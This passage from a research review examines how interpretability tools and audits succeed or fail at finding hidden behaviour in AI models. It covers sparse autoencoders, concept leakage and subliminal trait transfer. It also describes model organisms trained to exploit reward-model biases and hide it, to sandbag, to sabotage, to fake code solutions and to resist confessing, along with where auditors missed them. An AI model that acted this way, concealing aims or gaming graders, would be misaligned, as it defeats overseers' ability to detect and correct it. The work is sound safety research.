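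Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on these patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. If that holds for the models auditors examine, it is a strong argument that human categories limit what audits find.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got similar results. They also found adversarial examples that exploit a quirk of one trained network instead of a pattern in the data, so an odd response is not always a sign of an unfamiliar concept. When they built examples to fool one network but not others trained in the same way, small rotations, crops and colour changes restored the original answer about 86% of the time, compared with 4.5% for ordinary adversarial examples.

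The patterns also seem useful mainly to networks that learn from labelled examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested three other ways of training, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, the worst-performing method kept 31% of the accuracy it reached on natural pictures when the pictures were altered to leave only non-robust patterns to learn from, and 79% when they were altered to leave only robust ones. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust patterns as shortcuts for one kind of training. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, so they may rely less on patterns of this sort.

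### Concepts or artefacts

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects these patterns with "grue". Quine's account explains why people find "green" natural, but it doesn't show that categories we find unnatural must fail to predict. A network may have started from a different standard of similarity that works just as well.

Buckner also warns against treating every useful pattern as a discovery about the world, because it could be an *artefact*, something the method of observation adds. You can use a lens flare in a photograph to work out where the light was, but the flare was not in the scene. Buckner used to cycle through a forest where flickering sunlight reliably brought on a visual migraine, so the jagged shapes predicted the forest without being part of it. Other patterns are real even though people can't see them. Many birds, for example, have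 an extra type of colour receptor and can see markings on plumage that looks plain to us.

Buckner suggests checking whether different learning methods find the same pattern, and whether changing the pattern changes anything else about the object. Results for the first check are mixed. Networks with different architectures learn similar non-robust patterns, which is why an adversarial example made for one often fools another. But Li and colleagues found that these patterns are much less useful under other kinds of training.

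An auditor often doesn't need to know whether a pattern is an artefact, although a scientist does. If a model treats lens flares as evidence of daytime, the auditor has to know that to predict the model's answers, whether or not the flares are part of the scene.

It is less clear that these patterns are beyond human concepts. Buckner describes a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people did better than chance at guessing which labels networks had given to pictures that looked like nonsense. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small fragments of patterns that people recognise, though others respond to accidents of the dataset. A person might understand such a fragment if it were larger or had more contrast. Still, these patterns are the best example so far of a hidden factor that drives behaviour and that people would struggle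 to describe, rather than one they merely overlooked.

### What a model loses without the unexplained part

Researchers can test the unexplained part of a language model more directly. They replace an activation $a$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{a}$, let the model carry on, and measure how much worse it predicts the next word. The usual score compares this with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

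$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L(\hat{a}) - L(a)}{L(0) - L(a)}$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error. A score of 1 means that the missing part did not change $L$. De Santis and colleagues used this score to decide which SAE features they could discard from an image classifier, allowing the score to fall by only about 1 percentage point.

A reconstruction can score highly and still make the model seriously worse, because the score compares it with setting a whole layer to zero, which does far more damage. Suppose the error is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 when the layer is set to zero, and is 2.2 with the reconstruction. The score is then 0.98, but an increase from 2.0 to 2.2 could cancel the gains from a large part of the model's training. In 2024 OpenAI researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about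 as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The part that SAEs miss affects behaviour, but the test doesn't show what it contains. It may include unfamiliar concepts, familiar ones too rare for the SAE's dictionary to include, such as obscure towns, and any structure that doesn't fit the assumptions built into the SAE.

How much a model relies on the features an SAE does find also depends on the SAE. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word. Deleting them made the model less likely to produce the word in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven pairings of a model with a set of SAEs. With one family of SAEs, however, the word returned to within a factor of two of its earlier rank 96% to 98% of the time. The model relied more on features from other families of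 SAEs trained on it. An auditor who deletes a feature and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a 2026 conference paper, asked whether an explanation of an image classifier contains enough to reproduce the classifier's output. An explanation of this type lists a few concepts for each possible answer and how important each one is. If $p_{ik}$ is how strongly concept $k$ for answer $i$ is present and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its stated importance, the explanation implies a score of

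$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, p_{ik}$$

Kumar and Ahuja compare these scores with the classifier's own. They add nothing else to the calculation, because a person reading the explanation would have no other information.

Earlier measures of faithfulness were less strict. Kumar and Ahuja tested them on a perfect explanation, built from the classifier's own weights, and on deliberately bad ones. One measure still gave a perfect score when the importances were random. Another trained a small network to predict the classifier's answer from the concepts. Its predictions matched the classifier's top answer 97.6% of the time when the whole explanation was random, but only 9% of the time when the explanation was perfect. The network could apparently learn to predict the answer even without a faithful explanation.

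On the stricter measure, none of the seven methods tested was faithful. SAEs did best on object recognition. Their explanations gave the same top answer as the classifier for 99.2% of photographs, but on average they assigned 19.5% of the probability to the wrong answers. The next best method misplaced 38.4%. For a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, the SAE explanations differed from the model's estimates by an average of 3.67 years.

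An auditor who checked only the top answer would think the SAE explanations were nearly perfect, and could be wrong about which mistake the classifier was closest to making. None of this loss comes from human vocabulary, because Kumar and Ahuja tested the concepts as directions inside the network, before anyone had named them. They allowed only five concepts per answer in this comparison, and some methods improved steadily with more. They also tested only the last layer, where the calculation is simplest, so the results may not carry over to the middle layers that safety audits often examine.

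### Information that leaks past the names

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from scores for named concepts, but those scores can carry information that the names don't describe, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a bird classifier gives "yellow wings" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another. A person would read both scores as yes, but the model's final step can use the difference to tell the species apart.

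Leakage can be severe enough for random words to nearly match real concepts, as they did in De Santis and colleagues' bird test. De Santis and colleagues also cite a similar 2023 result by Yan and colleagues. Leakage may also help explain why Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models made fewer mistakes on bird photographs when both halves were trained together, since the concept scores could then carry extra information.

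One sign of leakage is an explanation in which the most important concepts matter much less than all the minor ones combined. De Santis and colleagues warn that leakage can start with the training labels. A labelling system given the information that a photograph shows a cardinal may mark "red feathers" as present even when the feathers are out of view, and the concept then partly encodes the species.

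Leaked information may be a familiar feature that nobody put on the concept list, such as beak length. De Santis and colleagues had success using ordinary names for the classifier's own concepts, which suggests that much of what bottleneck models miss is familiar, at least for photographs of everyday things.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a preference from data that has no visible connection with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. They gave a "teacher" model a fondness for an animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out any explicit reference to the animal, they trained a "student" model on the numbers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose owls more often than it had before training.

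Cloud and colleagues found this only when the teacher and student came from the same original model. A simplified calculation shows why that should help. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose weights have moved by a small amount $\Delta$, which includes its love of owls. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on the training questions change as the weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small training step of size $\eta$ towards those outputs changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, we take its product with $\Delta$:

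$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result can't be negative, whatever the questions are about. Training the student to imitate the teacher on numbers moves its weights towards the teacher's, so it can also pick up the teacher's love of owls. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ differs from the teacher's and nothing guarantees that the product is positive.

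A shared starting point helps a great deal but is not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small Pythia models on number lists from teachers that varied in how closely they were related to the students. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison model did, and measured how much those students' preference had risen.

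| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison model | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

All four results were stronger than chance would explain, though the last is tiny. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two larger models from different families, OLMo and Qwen, using number lists. Transfer between different models is easier when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs trained this way.

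People can partly describe how the numbers carry the preference. Tang and colleagues made new lists that kept only how often the teacher used each number, regardless of order or question. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A person can easily understand that a list contains slightly too many sevens but can't see that this has anything to do with owls, just as nobody could tell from the dictionary why Gemma would treat "lack" as a request for a short answer.

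Researchers disagree about whether the numbers preserve any of the trait's meaning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as if it were a random network, in which case a love of lions and a love of tigers need not produce similar numbers. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often became more likely to name related traits, and that similar traits formed clusters. This suggests that the numbers preserve at least some of the trait's meaning.

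The preference is an ordinary human concept, and an auditor may be able to find it by looking inside the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying traits by comparing the changes that training made to a student's weights with directions for words. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tries to put such effects into words. So subliminal learning is a serious problem for anyone who checks training data by reading it, but it is much weaker evidence that concept-based audits of the model itself must fail.

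### When a missing concept makes the others clash

The flat-earther's two distances seemed to contradict each other because she had no concept of depth. Parisini and colleagues call this kind of clash frustration. In addition to their sign test for it, they worked out how much a missing concept can reduce accuracy.

Their theorem covers any number of concepts. It assumes that the concepts follow a normal distribution and that the right answer depends on whether a weighted sum of them, plus some noise, is above zero. With one known and one unknown concept, the best accuracy anyone can reach from the known concept is

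$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{v\left(w_k + w_u\,c/v\right)^2}{w_u^2\, s + n}}$$

Here $w_k$ and $w_u$ are the weights of the known and unknown concepts, $v$ is the variance of the known concept, and $c$ is their covariance. The term $s$ is the part of the unknown concept's variance that the known one can't predict, and $n$ is the noise variance.

If both weights and $v$ are 1, and $s$ and $n$ are both 0.5, then the denominator is 1, and the square root is $1 + c$ as long as $c$ is above −1.

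| Covariance $c$ | $1 + c$ | Best accuracy from the known concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75% |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 81% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 65% |

When the two concepts are positively correlated, the known one partly stands in for the missing one. When they are negatively correlated, their effects partly cancel, and the known concept looks less important than it is. At a covariance of −1 the effects would cancel completely, and someone who had only the known concept could do no better than guess. This example illustrates the accuracy formula but not frustration, which requires two known concepts that can conflict.

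Parisini and colleagues also trained models on 600 artificial datasets with 50 concepts each, of which 10 to 40 were known. Bottleneck models averaged 69.9% accuracy when the unknown concepts conflicted with the known ones, 71.8% when they were compatible, and 78.3% when the two sets were unrelated. Unrestricted models scored about 94% in all three cases, so the tasks were about equally hard.

The formula doesn't explain these drops well. By itself, a correlation in either direction makes the known concepts informative about the unknown ones, which should raise accuracy. A clash should reduce accuracy through one term of the formula, but that term didn't differ reliably between the clashing and fitting datasets ($p = 0.74$). The main cause may be that the bottleneck models became much worse at estimating the known concepts, whose estimates the formula assumes are exact.

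The sign test is also limited, because it can work only when different directions matter for different inputs. It gives more weight to directions that affect the prediction, averaged over inputs where the classifier is unsure. If one direction decided every prediction, the signs would always agree, and the test could never detect frustration, whatever was missing.

Parisini and colleagues then tried the test on two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the hidden concept was the intensity of the sentiment, which goes with both. The second task was telling gulls from terns in 887 photographs. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, which tend to occur together in these birds, and the hidden concept was a solid wing pattern, which goes with white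 upperparts but not with a gull-like shape.

For each task, Parisini and colleagues trained one bottleneck model on the two known concepts and another on all three, and repeated this on ten splits of the data. Frustration between the two known concepts was lower when the model also had the third ($p = 0.0488$ in both tasks). This is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the ten splits share most of their training data, which makes the evidence weaker still. Average accuracy rose from 73% to 81% for sarcasm and from 64% to 76% for the birds, but neither gain was statistically significant ($p = 0.058$ and $0.097$). They didn't try adding a third concept that fitted in with the other two, so some of the improvement may come from having any extra concept.

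In both tasks, the researchers removed a familiar concept, which they chose because it clashed with the others. The test may help an auditor notice that her list is incomplete. If the missing concept were unfamiliar, the test would point her to an SAE direction that conflicts with two concepts she knows, but she would still have to work out what that direction means.

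## What audits of models with known hidden behaviour have found and missed

Nobody has a complete list of what drives an ordinary model's behaviour, so when an audit finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the audit may have failed. Researchers therefore test audits on *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a particular hidden behaviour. One group trains the model, another audits it without knowing what the behaviour is, and the first group checks the answer.

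Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit methods on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and on two harmless models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The harmless models matter because an auditor who flagged every model would also have caught all three saboteurs.

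### A model that exploits its grader

In 2025, Marks and colleagues set a harder problem, using a model that conceals its aim. Companies often train a language model using a *reward model*, which scores the language model's answers by imitating human ratings. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Marks and colleagues first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong and avoided telling people to see a doctor.

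The biases left out of the second stage show whether a model has learned a general aim or just a list of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3. When they trained it to prefer answers that exploited more biases, it also became more likely to exploit the five they had held out. At least in this replication, something seems to connect the habits, and a complete audit should find it.

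*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams audited the original model and three found the hidden objective. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success in this earlier work depended on access to the training data, where auditors could come across the invented documents.

People can audit a model organism only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but language models can start afresh as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 Anthropic project, Bricken and colleagues gave the same problem to an agent that could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Bricken and colleagues had used this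 problem while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar problem.

### What happened when auditors had an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 to test NLAs, which describe activations in free text. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the original experiment. It could prompt the audited model, and in different runs it also had an SAE, an NLA, a search tool for the training data, or a combination of these. It had to find the root cause of the model's misbehaviour and as many individual behaviours as possible.

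To win, an audit report had to establish that the model knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits. The auditor could cite the Oxford study, training documents that described the biases, or internal evidence that the model regarded its own behaviour as an example of them. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the rule about internal evidence because an earlier version of the grader gave it too little weight. The rule is reasonable, but it probably helps NLAs more than SAEs, because an NLA can output the phrase "known reward model biases", while an SAE needs a feature with a suitable label.

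Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. The NLA helped, but most audits that used it still failed.

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | More wins | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only, including the invented documents | No gain | No reliable gain |
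| All stages of training | More wins | No reliable gain |

Auditors with only the pretraining text did better than auditors with all the data, who mostly searched the later training stages, where they expected misalignment to begin. Those with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, so the idea of a reward model was familiar enough for them to think of it without help.

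The reports cited SAE features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. The NLA's texts sometimes mentioned the general idea, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. On a separate set of nine prompts, some texts mentioned the Oxford study. But the NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual behaviours that auditors found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause.

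### Why the SAE missed the general idea

This looks like a case in which labels were too narrow, but the SAE's training data or the choice of layer could also be responsible, and neither is related to how people form categories.

The most direct evidence is for the effect of the SAE's training data. Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The SAE in the 2026 audits was also trained only on generic text. However, the invented documents could help in two ways, by making the SAE more likely to learn a feature for reward-model bias and by giving the labeller examples that state the idea outright.

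Results from the Llama copy suggest that an SAE can contain a useful feature even if it wasn't trained on the invented documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues took a public SAE that had not been trained on them and examined the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers. One was also active on the invented documents and when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, used needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote.

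Before this training, the same feature in Llama was active mainly on technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, and also on text about machine learning. A labeller working from those examples might call it "technical terminology", which would give an auditor little reason to look further. That label would be accurate for the original model but out of date for the retrained one. A labeller who saw the retrained model's answers might choose a more accurate label.

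Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues knew what they were looking for when they picked out this feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know. They give examples of when the feature is active but don't measure how often it is active when the model isn't exploiting a bias.

The layer also matters. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on a later layer, the texts often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, much like the SAE's features. The choice of layer can't explain why the NLA beat the SAE in the audits, because both used the same one, just before the model's midpoint. But earlier research had already found a feature for reward-model bias at that layer, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

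The NLA also had the advantage of starting as a copy of the retrained model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from the invented documents. It might have detected only the misplaced chocolate in an activation and produced the explanation from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. The audits therefore don't show how much of the NLA's success came from having more words available.

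The evidence that the labels were at the wrong level of generality is weaker. "Chocolate in recipes" may be a good label for the feature it describes. The behaviours grouped under reward-model bias, such as chocolate in a salad dressing, needless decimals and missing medical advice, have almost nothing in common except their supposed cause. In this respect the category resembles "furniture", which had no shared attributes on Rosch's corrected lists. A labeller who saw only the behaviours might describe each one separately and miss what connects them.

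That would support the modest version of the argument for a limit, but it would not be evidence of a concept that people lack, since anyone can understand "things that reward models wrongly prefer" once somebody suggests it. None of these experiments shows that labellers made this mistake.

*Diff Mining* (2026) uses a different tool, which looks for words that a model has become more likely to produce since its extra training. For this type of model, some of the words it found were too narrow, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases. "AI" also appeared near the top of the results, which the paper counts as finding the overall theme. That word is a useful clue but too broad, because an auditor would still have to work out that the theme was reward models and their mistakes.

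### What happened with other hidden behaviours

Results from one unusual model may not apply to others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess captured the core of the behaviour, and vague guesses did not count.

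An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, without looking inside the target model. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

In one case an SAE seemed to help. Some models were sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. For one of these models, the chat-only agent discovered this in 1 run out of 16, and an agent with an SAE did so in 8. The second agent asked about policy because it had seen features about AI governance and criticism of government. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. However, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues had developed their tools on 12 models that included this one, so it is a favourable test.

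Agents also missed behaviours when they had relevant evidence. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. SAE features pointed to "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents asked general questions about coding and puzzles instead of testing for this kind of cheating. Another group of models became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of their conversations described this directly, but agents misread it as sycophancy.

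In the second mistake, the auditor replaced an accurate description, enthusiasm, with a more familiar category, sycophancy. People have words for both, so the auditor didn't lack a concept. Auditors often look for sycophancy in AI models, which may be why it came to mind first.

Feature labels can also mislead auditors. *Sandbagging* means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors did not use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. A later analysis of one of the sandbagging models found a feature that was more active on tests and was labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". An auditor who saw this label might suspect sandbagging, but could also conclude that the model was being honest about its limits. The researchers disagree about how useful SAEs would have been.

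How researchers train a model organism can affect audit results as much as which behaviour they choose. Averaged over tools, AuditBench's agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also concludes that training methods strongly affect how easily interpretability tools can reveal a planted behaviour. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is hard to put into words.

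### Every planted behaviour has a description

The behaviours in these experiments vary a good deal, but all of them are easy to describe.

| Experiment | What researchers planted |
|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' model | Exploiting supposed biases of reward models |
| Sandbagging game | Deliberately doing badly on tests |
| Overt saboteurs | Sabotaging Anthropic |
| AuditBench: treatment of users | Flattery; agreeing with users who are wrong; encouraging emotional attachment; growing steadily more peppy; giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback |
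| AuditBench: opinions and loyalties | Withholding information that could harm animals; defending the dignity of objects; favouring Russia's interests; doubting AI regulation; promoting itself |
| AuditBench: flawed or dishonest work | Faking solutions to programming problems; inventing citations; writing reward functions that can be gamed; hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data |

The AuditBench paper's short descriptions of its 14 behaviours are 7 to 19 words long, with an average of 11. A few use technical terms, but none describes a grouping that people would struggle to understand.

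Testing only behaviours that people can describe is almost unavoidable with this method. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues give a written description of the behaviour to a language model, which generates the training material. A grader later compares the auditor's guesses with the same description. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also scores using words, by having a language model judge how relevant a tool's description of the activations is to the true behaviour. If nobody could describe a behaviour, a grader of this kind would have nothing to compare the auditor's answer with.

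These benchmarks can therefore estimate how often auditors find behaviours that people can name, $p_N$, but not how often they find behaviours that people can't, $p_U$. If a share $q$ of a model's hidden behaviours is of the second kind, the overall rate is

$$p = (1-q)\,p_N + q\,p_U$$

Suppose $p_N$ is 0.58, the rate for AuditBench's best tool, and $q$ is 0.2, meaning one hidden behaviour in five has no ready description. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.46, if auditors never find the unnamed behaviours, to 0.66, if they always do. Nobody knows the real value of $q$ either. If it is close to zero, the benchmarks cover nearly everything that matters.

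Developing tools on named behaviours could also make them worse at finding behaviours without names. Before AuditBench's agents see any SAE features, a language model filters them, with instructions to leave out a feature when in doubt and specifically to exclude those with no meaningful description. A second filter removes places in the text where the active features share no clear theme, on the assumption that these are mostly noise. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues set this filter to the level that gave the most useful evidence about known behaviours. Both filters make sense when there are thousands of features to examine, but they would probably remove a feature that represents an unnamed grouping before anyone could investigate it.

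A model may also learn something slightly different from what its trainers described. Suppose they train a model to give Anthropic staff only positive feedback, and it learns to respond this way to anyone who writes like a researcher. An auditor who reported the trainers' description would be marked correct, even though she would wrongly predict how the model treats a researcher at another company. To catch this error, the trainers would have to test her predictions on new cases as well as grade her description.

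According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. In one of a few encouraging cases, a language model checking AuditBench detected that some of the target models were adding invented user replies to the end of their answers. The researchers traced this to a mistake in the training data and retrained the models.

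NLAs helped with a similar problem in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts suggested the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which the question was in English but the answer was still in the original language. In both cases auditors found something that nobody had planned or described beforehand. But researchers can report an unplanned behaviour only after somebody has noticed and described it, so such cases can't show how many others auditors missed.

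## An experiment that would test for the limit

An experiment could include behaviour that nobody can describe if its trigger is defined through examples and the auditor's report is tested on whether it predicts new cases. A search found several studies similar to the design proposed below, but none that varies how well a trigger fits human categories while keeping everything else equal.

### The closest existing experiments

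Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, gave image classifiers known blindspots by mislabelling some of their training pictures. They then tested four automated methods for finding those blindspots. In computer-drawn pictures of shapes, where each blindspot combined five to seven attributes, three of the methods found the more specific blindspots less often. All four did so in photographs, where a specific blindspot might be "elephants with people" and a general one "zebras". The methods cluster pictures without using words, so human vocabulary can't explain the difference. The more specific blindspots also covered fewer pictures, which may be the cause.

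*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) varied the kind of trigger instead. A classifier gave a particular wrong answer when a picture contained a small added patch, was redrawn in a certain style (such as elephant skin), or contained a certain everyday object. Nine tools generated pictures meant to reveal each trigger, and 1,000 people tried to pick the correct trigger from eight options. No tool was generally successful at revealing the style triggers. The correct answer was among the options and people could easily recognise it, so the failure came from the tools.

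Familiar triggers can also be hard to find because they are complicated. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten named properties. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. For models not trained to explain themselves, the agent's accuracy fell from 94% when the rule used one property to 57% when it used four, not far above guessing. Adding SAE features changed these figures by less than a percentage point.

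*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (Cordella and Cappelli, 2026) is the study that varies categories most directly, though it doesn't audit a model. In it, a program had to work out an invented language that merges colour with motion and has no word for shape. The program started with 32 candidate meanings for each word. It couldn't recover two further words whose meanings were outside that list, one of which depended on earlier events. When a language model proposed extra candidates for it to test, the program recovered 18% of such words with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 72% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and accepted no wrong meanings. This fits the modest version of the argument for a limit, in which success depends on whether the program has the right hypothesis to test. But people wrote the rules for all of these words, so none was beyond human understanding.

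### Six kinds of trigger

Researchers would take a model that describes pictures and train copies of it to add something odd but harmless, such as a closing sentence about the tide, whenever a picture belonged to a particular category. Each condition would use a different kind of category.

| Condition | Example of a trigger | What a low success rate might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Basic level | Dogs | The audit tools don't work on this kind of model |
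| Broader | Animals | Auditors settle for a familiar level that is too narrow |
| Narrower | Beagles | Auditors settle for a familiar level that is too broad |
| Named in another language but not in English | Things that fit together tightly (Korean *kkita*) | An auditor's language affects what she thinks of |
| Compact but unnamed | A tight cluster in the model's activations that people don't have a name for | Human categories limit the audit |
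| Arbitrary mixture | Pictures from dozens of unrelated clusters | The category is too complicated for anyone |

The arbitrary mixture is a control for the compact unnamed condition. People have no name for either kind of category, but the model already treats the members of a compact one as similar. If auditors did equally badly on both, the tools would not be helping them benefit from how the model organises its pictures.

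*Lexical Consensus* (2026) offers a partial template for the mixtures. It taught artificial agents Lewis Carroll's invented words, such as "slithy". Some of the words stood for one category of pictures and others for several categories together. An audit would need much larger mixtures, because English can easily describe a small one, such as "teapots, ladders or frogs".

In every condition, researchers should train the behaviour using only examples. If they used written descriptions for the named categories, the name would appear in the training data, and auditors might find it there. Varied examples may also teach the category better. Mun and colleagues trained a small model on stories about invented groups, such as "pezzdens", which are fast. The model adjusted to context better after training on a mixture that included examples, exceptions and explanations than after training on repeated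 bare statements of the rule.

### Choosing and checking the categories

To find candidates for the compact unnamed condition, researchers could cluster a large set of pictures using the activations of a separate model. If they used the audited model's own SAE to choose the categories, they would guarantee that the SAE had suitable features. They could score how well each picture fits its cluster with

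$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance from the other members and $b$ is its average distance from the nearest other cluster. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 5, the score is 0.6. In an arbitrary mixture, most pictures would be closer to some outside cluster than to the other members, so their scores would be negative. The categories would also have to pass this check in the model that researchers planned to train.

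The next step is to measure how much speakers agree on a name for each category. Perhaps 40 speakers of each of several unrelated languages would see 20 pictures from a category beside 20 similar pictures that don't belong to it, and write down a name for the category. A category could count as named if 80% of speakers gave the same name, and as unnamed if no name reached 20% in any of the languages. The Korean example would need high agreement among Korean speakers and low agreement among English speakers.

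*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check. For each of 100 concepts from a language model, annotators saw the most distinctive words but not the existing label. They named the concept, using about four words on average, and rated how recognisable it was from 1 to 5. Other annotators then scored those names alongside misleading ones that belonged to neighbouring concepts.

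People can agree on a name that doesn't fit, so someone else should test the name by using it to sort new pictures. The same test would measure how long a description the category needs. Several people who know which pictures belong would write descriptions of different lengths, and the measure would be the length of the shortest one that lets a stranger sort new pictures accurately.

Speakers should also rate how typical each picture is of the category. If the dog pictures were all typical and the animal pictures included sponges and worms, a difference in success could come from the examples rather than the category's level. For a category without a name, raters could judge how well each picture goes with a sample of the others. The main score should exclude borderline pictures, on which raters disagree.

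This screening would produce a useful result before anyone audited a model. If nearly every compact cluster had an agreed name or an easy description, that would support the view that models and people share categories. If hundreds of clusters had neither, researchers could use data instead of speculation to estimate how many machine concepts lack names.

### What has to be equal

Pictures of animals are more common than pictures of beagles, so researchers would have to select the training pictures so that every trigger appeared equally often. The triggers also have to be equally common in the pictures auditors can examine, and each should be rare there, perhaps one picture in 200. If the model mentioned the tide for every eighth picture, an auditor could work out the trigger without any tools.

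**Strength of the behaviour.** Casper and colleagues' patch and style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of pictures, but their everyday objects worked on only 31% to 43%, which makes the kinds of trigger hard to compare. *The Model Organism Lottery* shows that strength can be matched by adjusting the amount of training, which brought nearly all versions of a model to within six percentage points of a reference version's rate of the same behaviour.

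**How well the model learned the category.** A model trained to mention the tide for beagles might also do so for other small dogs. An auditor who reported "small dogs" would then have described the model correctly, even though the researchers intended only beagles. *How to train your model organism* recommends measuring the behaviour on matched inputs with and without the trigger. Here, the inputs without the trigger should be similar pictures just outside the category. Some models will fail this check. In Plumb and colleagues' main set of photographic tests, only 65 of 90 classifiers learned all their intended blindspots, and failures were more common for specific blindspots. Dropping the models that fail could leave an unusually easy set of narrow categories, so researchers should report how many they dropped from each condition.

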